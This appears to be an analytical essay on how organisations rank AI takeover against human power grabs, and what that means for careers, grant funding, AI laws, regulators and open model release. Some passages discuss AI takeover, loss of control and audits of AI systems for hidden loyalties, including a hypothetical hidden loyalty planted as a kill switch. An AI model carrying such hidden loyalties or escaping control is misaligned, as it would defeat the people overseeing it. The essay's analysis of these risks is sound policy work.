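80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the top problem since 2016, according to its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), but it decided only in 2025 to do little or no further research into careers outside AI. That order suggests the ranking was a reason for the decision rather than an excuse for it, but the ranking alone cannot explain a change that came nine years later. The organisation's belief that AGI could arrive by 2030 probably mattered more, although an adviser who ranked AI near the bottom would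 hardly have made the same change because of that forecast.

Another test is whether a ranking ever goes against its author's interests. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asks for a law that would let the US government block the release of dangerous models, including Anthropic's. That is a real concession from a company that sells models, but it is smaller than it looks because the law would apply to Anthropic's competitors too.

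Spending is a better guide to priorities than essays are. In his January ranking, Amodei placed democratic governments second and AI developers fourth among those who might use AI to seize power. But the two proposals he published with his later essay, which Anthropic promises to back with substantial money, are about model testing and job losses. He offers measures against abuse by the US government only as ideas to consider, so his ranking would be a poor guide to what his company pays for. The ranking may still be sincere. The tests would cover dangers outside it, such as biological weapons and loss of control, and Anthropic may think Congress is more likely to pass them.

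An experiment could separate the two explanations more clearly. A career adviser could show half its readers a list with AI takeover first and the other half a list with human takeover first, then compare the groups' jobs two years later. If the two groups had similar jobs, the order of the list would have made little difference.

### Money and research

80,000 Hours calls AI takeover its top-rated problem and places extreme power concentration below it, but *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* describes loss of control, concentrated power and engineered pandemics, in that order, as "nearly tied". 80,000 Hours places gradual disempowerment lower, among its "emerging priorities", so people who fear competition most will find their main worry outside the core list.

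80,000 Hours is unsure how likely or severe AI-enabled power grabs are, and thinks concentrated power might not add much danger if people dealt with the other problems. It notes that concentration could even reduce other dangers, because a developer without competitors would have less reason to neglect safety, and fewer people could misuse dangerous AI if only one actor had it. But it argues that regulation and technical progress could reduce those dangers without a dictatorship, and that a struggle for sole control might make everyone more reckless.

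80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, but only "tens" focus directly on stopping people from using AI to concentrate power. It concluded in 2025 that power grabs might be even more important to work on than AI takeover because so few people work on them.

How much neglectedness matters depends on how quickly extra work becomes less useful. In comparing AI with global health, 80,000 Hours assumes logarithmic returns, so each doubling of resources achieves the same amount. If a problem has importance *S*, which here includes how solvable it is, and already receives resources *R*, the total benefit is proportional to *S* × ln *R*, and one more unit of resources adds about *S* / *R*. If "tens" means 30 people and the two problems are equally important, one more researcher would do about 33 times as much good on concentrated power as on alignment. Alignment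 would therefore have to be about 33 times as important for an extra researcher to do equal good on either problem.

Probably no one at 80,000 Hours believes this. More likely, the formula fails for very small fields, where newcomers have few jobs, few teachers and no agreed plan. 80,000 Hours says that hardly any jobs exist and nobody yet knows what works. If the formula does fail there, the first few dozen people should mostly find out what is worth doing, and the advantage of a neglected field may appear only after they succeed.

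MacAskill guesses that AI safety receives 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, as work on preventing AI-enabled human takeover. He has an interest in the subject, since he co-founded 80,000 Hours and established Forethought, whose researchers study AI-enabled coups. His estimate covers only people working on AI safety and in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Judges, journalists and election officials also help prevent people from seizing power, and including them would shrink the ratio or reverse it. But few of them are preparing for AI that could make their work ineffective.

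Funders have published too few figures to check his guess. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public round of grants on AI-enabled power concentration, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. The *FAR.AI* entry on Longterm Wiki, a site that compiles grant records, lists a single grant of $28.7 million over three years from Open Philanthropy to FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. That is about seven times the $4 million round. The comparison fits MacAskill's view that safety gets much more, but one large grant cannot establish a ratio for a whole field.

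More money has since become available. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, offered typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year across twelve areas. The February summit, where attendees wanted more work on human takeover, may have encouraged this increase, but it did not start the funding, because the $4 million round came before it.

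Funders also consider what they can change, which may not be what they fear most. Longview Philanthropy plans to concentrate its work on government use of AI in democracies, because it thinks authoritarian governments are much harder to influence. A donor could therefore agree with Amodei that the Chinese Communist Party is the greatest danger and still pay for better oversight in Washington.

Other donors worry about different dangers. The Future of Life Institute has funded an index of how AI helps concentrate power in every type of government, including mature democracies. Humanity AI is a coalition of funders interested in AI's effects on democratic society. None of its first grants went to organisations that do technical safety research, according to Granted AI, a blog for grant applicants.

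### Why Hadshar hesitates

Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration, is unsure which remedies to favour. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, she described three routes to concentrated power: people might seize it deliberately, become so rich that governments depend on them, or leave the public too confused to resist. These routes can reinforce one another. Nobody knows which matters most, and a remedy for one may do little about the others.

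Some remedies also take power from one dangerous actor and give it to another. Hadshar's example is auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties, which would make a corporate coup harder. But a well-meaning company might have built in a hidden loyalty so that it could switch off its AI system if a government used the system to seize power, and the audit would remove that protection too.

This is a weak defence of hidden loyalties, because outsiders could not tell a well-meaning company from a plotter. But her wider point is sound, since even a tool that helps citizens organise would also help people organise a coup.

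For now she leans towards remedies that would help on all three routes, such as better forecasting and fact-checking tools, and giving legislators, judges and investigative journalists access to the best AI. She told Qureshi that audits for hidden loyalties were useful but narrower. Her preference makes sense when nobody knows which route is most likely, but better information protects people only while they can still act on it.

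### Join, regulate or campaign

People who fear misaligned AI most have an obvious reason to join a developer, because developers have the most capable models. Neel Nanda, for example, leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how models work internally. 80,000 Hours reports that he had expected to go into finance or take a master's degree, and was sceptical of longtermism, the view that helping future generations should be a key moral priority. He came to think that AGI threatened people alive today and that he could do something concrete about it.

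The organisation had introduced him to researchers and helped him find internships, which may have influenced him more than its ranking did. It also chose his story from among many. But his work is useful under more than one ranking, because a method that reveals an AI's real aims might expose a hidden loyalty as well as misalignment.

Karnofsky's choice is harder to judge. In 2021 he warned that people would overrate helping the right side win. He now works at Anthropic, which argues that a careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research if it dropped out of the race. Someone who fears AI developers most could answer that he led the policy rewrite that removed Anthropic's pledge to pause, so a cautious person inside the company helped make it less bound by its promises.

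Yudkowsky and Soares campaign from outside the AI companies. If anyone who builds superintelligence would lose control of it, a talented person who joins even the most careful company may only help bring about disaster sooner. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, distrusts insiders for a different reason, which is that so much power would tempt even good people.

His argument applies much more strongly to people who join a company to help it win than to people who join to watch it, because employees may be the only people able to notice a plot. The type of work therefore matters as much as the employer. A security engineer at a developer could reduce the risk of both a coup and theft, while a colleague who made the models stronger could increase both.

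Different government jobs also suit people with different rankings. Work like Emil Michael's at the Pentagon suits people who trust elected governments more than companies. People who fear companies most could work for a regulator, and those who fear their own government could work for the officials who investigate it. Longview Philanthropy wants to support inspectors general, who look for abuse inside government agencies, and the committees through which legislators oversee those agencies. It also offers money for training and career changes, which makes it cheaper for people to change jobs when their ranking changes.

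Skills and opportunities may matter more to a career choice than how the dangers are ranked. 80,000 Hours advises people to take an excellent opportunity on a second-tier problem over a mediocre one on the top problem. When the leading problems are nearly tied, skills and opportunities will usually outweigh the ranking. This advice also makes it easier to excuse a choice, since a person who wants a well-paid job at an AI developer can always say that it suits her skills. A fair check would be to ask her, before she has any offers, what evidence about an employer would make her turn down a job there or resign.

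### What each law assumes

A law against an AI danger assumes that someone is dangerous and that someone else will help contain them. People who agree on who is dangerous can still disagree on who will help.

| Measure | Main danger it assumes | Whom it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | Careless or secretive developers | Regulators and the public |
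| Chip export controls | Rival states | The exporting government and its allies |
| Limits on government surveillance | One's own state | Courts and legislators |
| Competition policy | Monopoly in AI markets | Competition authorities |
| US–China dialogue | The race between states | The two governments |
| White House Accord | Developers' carelessness | Mostly the developers themselves |

Amodei describes the three state laws as transparency laws. Anthropic supported them so that developers would have to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. People who fear developers and people who fear misaligned AI can both support such laws, so a legislature need not decide which group is right. Amodei no longer thinks transparency is enough, and wants qualified outsiders to test the most capable models for dangers involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of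 control and automated AI research.

The EU AI Act regulates governments as well as AI developers. It restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, but it exempts military and national security uses, which people who fear governments most would want it to cover.

Amodei's proposals for the United States in *Policy on the AI Exponential* go further on this point. He would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons against people inside the country and stop the government buying bulk personal data that it can analyse for surveillance. He would also give anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government access to AI at least as capable as the government's own. The last proposal is unusual because it doesn't rely on officials restraining themselves, though someone would still have to check which AI the government had used.

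Chip export controls are based on his fear of China, and he wants Congress and allied countries to tighten them. The US–China dialogue, which the two governments agreed to in September 2026 according to Axios, suits people who fear the race itself more than they fear either country. Export controls may give China a reason to negotiate, but they also show that the United States intends to stay ahead, which makes a promise of mutual restraint harder to believe.

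The White House Accord, also from September 2026, is a voluntary agreement by developers to admit outside evaluators. This could help if developers are careless and willing to learn. If they rush mainly because they are competing, the accord is a promise to be careful with no penalty for breaking it, and such a promise changes nothing in the two-developer game. People who fear that companies will seize power have the least reason to value the accord, since a company planning a coup could decide what the evaluators saw.

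Competition policy gives little comfort to people who fear the race itself, since breaking up the leading developer would add a competitor.

### A strong regulator

Giving a regulator the power to stop a dangerous release would reduce the danger from careless developers, but it could also give officials control over which companies survive. 80,000 Hours warns that more government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

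Suppose, to use invented figures, that the new power would reduce the chance of a disaster caused by a developer from 4% to 2%, but raise the chance that officials use their control of AI to seize power from 1% to 1.5%. The first risk falls by four times as much as the second rises, so the law is worth having unless a seizure of power by officials would be more than four times as bad as the disaster. People who accept these probabilities could still disagree about the law, because some think a permanent dictatorship would be far worse than a disaster from which a country can recover.

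The details of the law change the second figure. Amodei would limit the power to block releases to the four dangers that testers would look for, add protection against political favouritism, and let private organisations do the testing under government supervision. Private testers would make it harder for an official to invent a danger. The limit to four dangers may help less. Almost any leading model can help with AI research or break into computers, so a government that wanted to punish a company could probably find a reason within the list. Public test results and a quick appeal to a court would therefore protect companies better than a narrow list alone.

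Transparency laws carry less of this risk because they make developers disclose information without giving anyone a veto. However, somebody has to be able to act on what developers report. OpenAI's missed alerts are a discouraging example, since its staff had the information and let the tests continue.

Hadshar told Qureshi that there would be no robust answer if a country had to choose between unchecked companies and an overpowerful government. When people are asked whether they would rather have Google or the US government as dictator of the world, some choose Google because they expect it to be more competent. Others choose the government because it represents people and faces stronger checks. The second group's reason is weaker than it sounds, since a dictator would have escaped those checks. But courts and elections can still stop a government that has not yet escaped them, which is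 a good reason to strengthen both before giving a regulator more power.

### Open release

When a developer releases a model openly, anyone can download and run it. No company can then withdraw the model from a country or a critic, and independent researchers can examine it. This disperses power, so people who fear a monopoly or a corporate coup have good reason to want open release.

The same release helps terrorists, because further training can easily remove an open model's safeguards, as the Future of Life Institute notes in describing a project it funds. If a closed model turns out to help people make biological weapons, its developer can switch that ability off, but the developer of an open model cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

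Open release may also disperse less power than its supporters hope. A citizen with one computer and a company with a million chips can download the same model, but the company can run far more copies. And if developers release only their older models, they keep exclusive access to the strongest ones, which makes a coup easier.

Some arrangements fall between the extremes. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best capabilities widely when that is safe, and otherwise with several trusted parties, such as Congress and auditors. This would put a check on the developer without giving every user dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute is offering funding for research on safeguards that users cannot easily remove. If that research succeeds, the conflict would become much less severe.

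Until then, the decision should depend on how much the model helps with weapons. Releasing one that helps little can disperse power at modest risk, and even people who rank pandemics first could accept that. When a model would let many more people start a pandemic, a single release could do enormous and permanent damage, while legislators and auditors can limit the developer's power without everyone having a copy. People who fear governments most will dislike relying on legislators and auditors, and could reasonably insist that some of the parties trusted with this job be outside the government's control, perhaps in another country.
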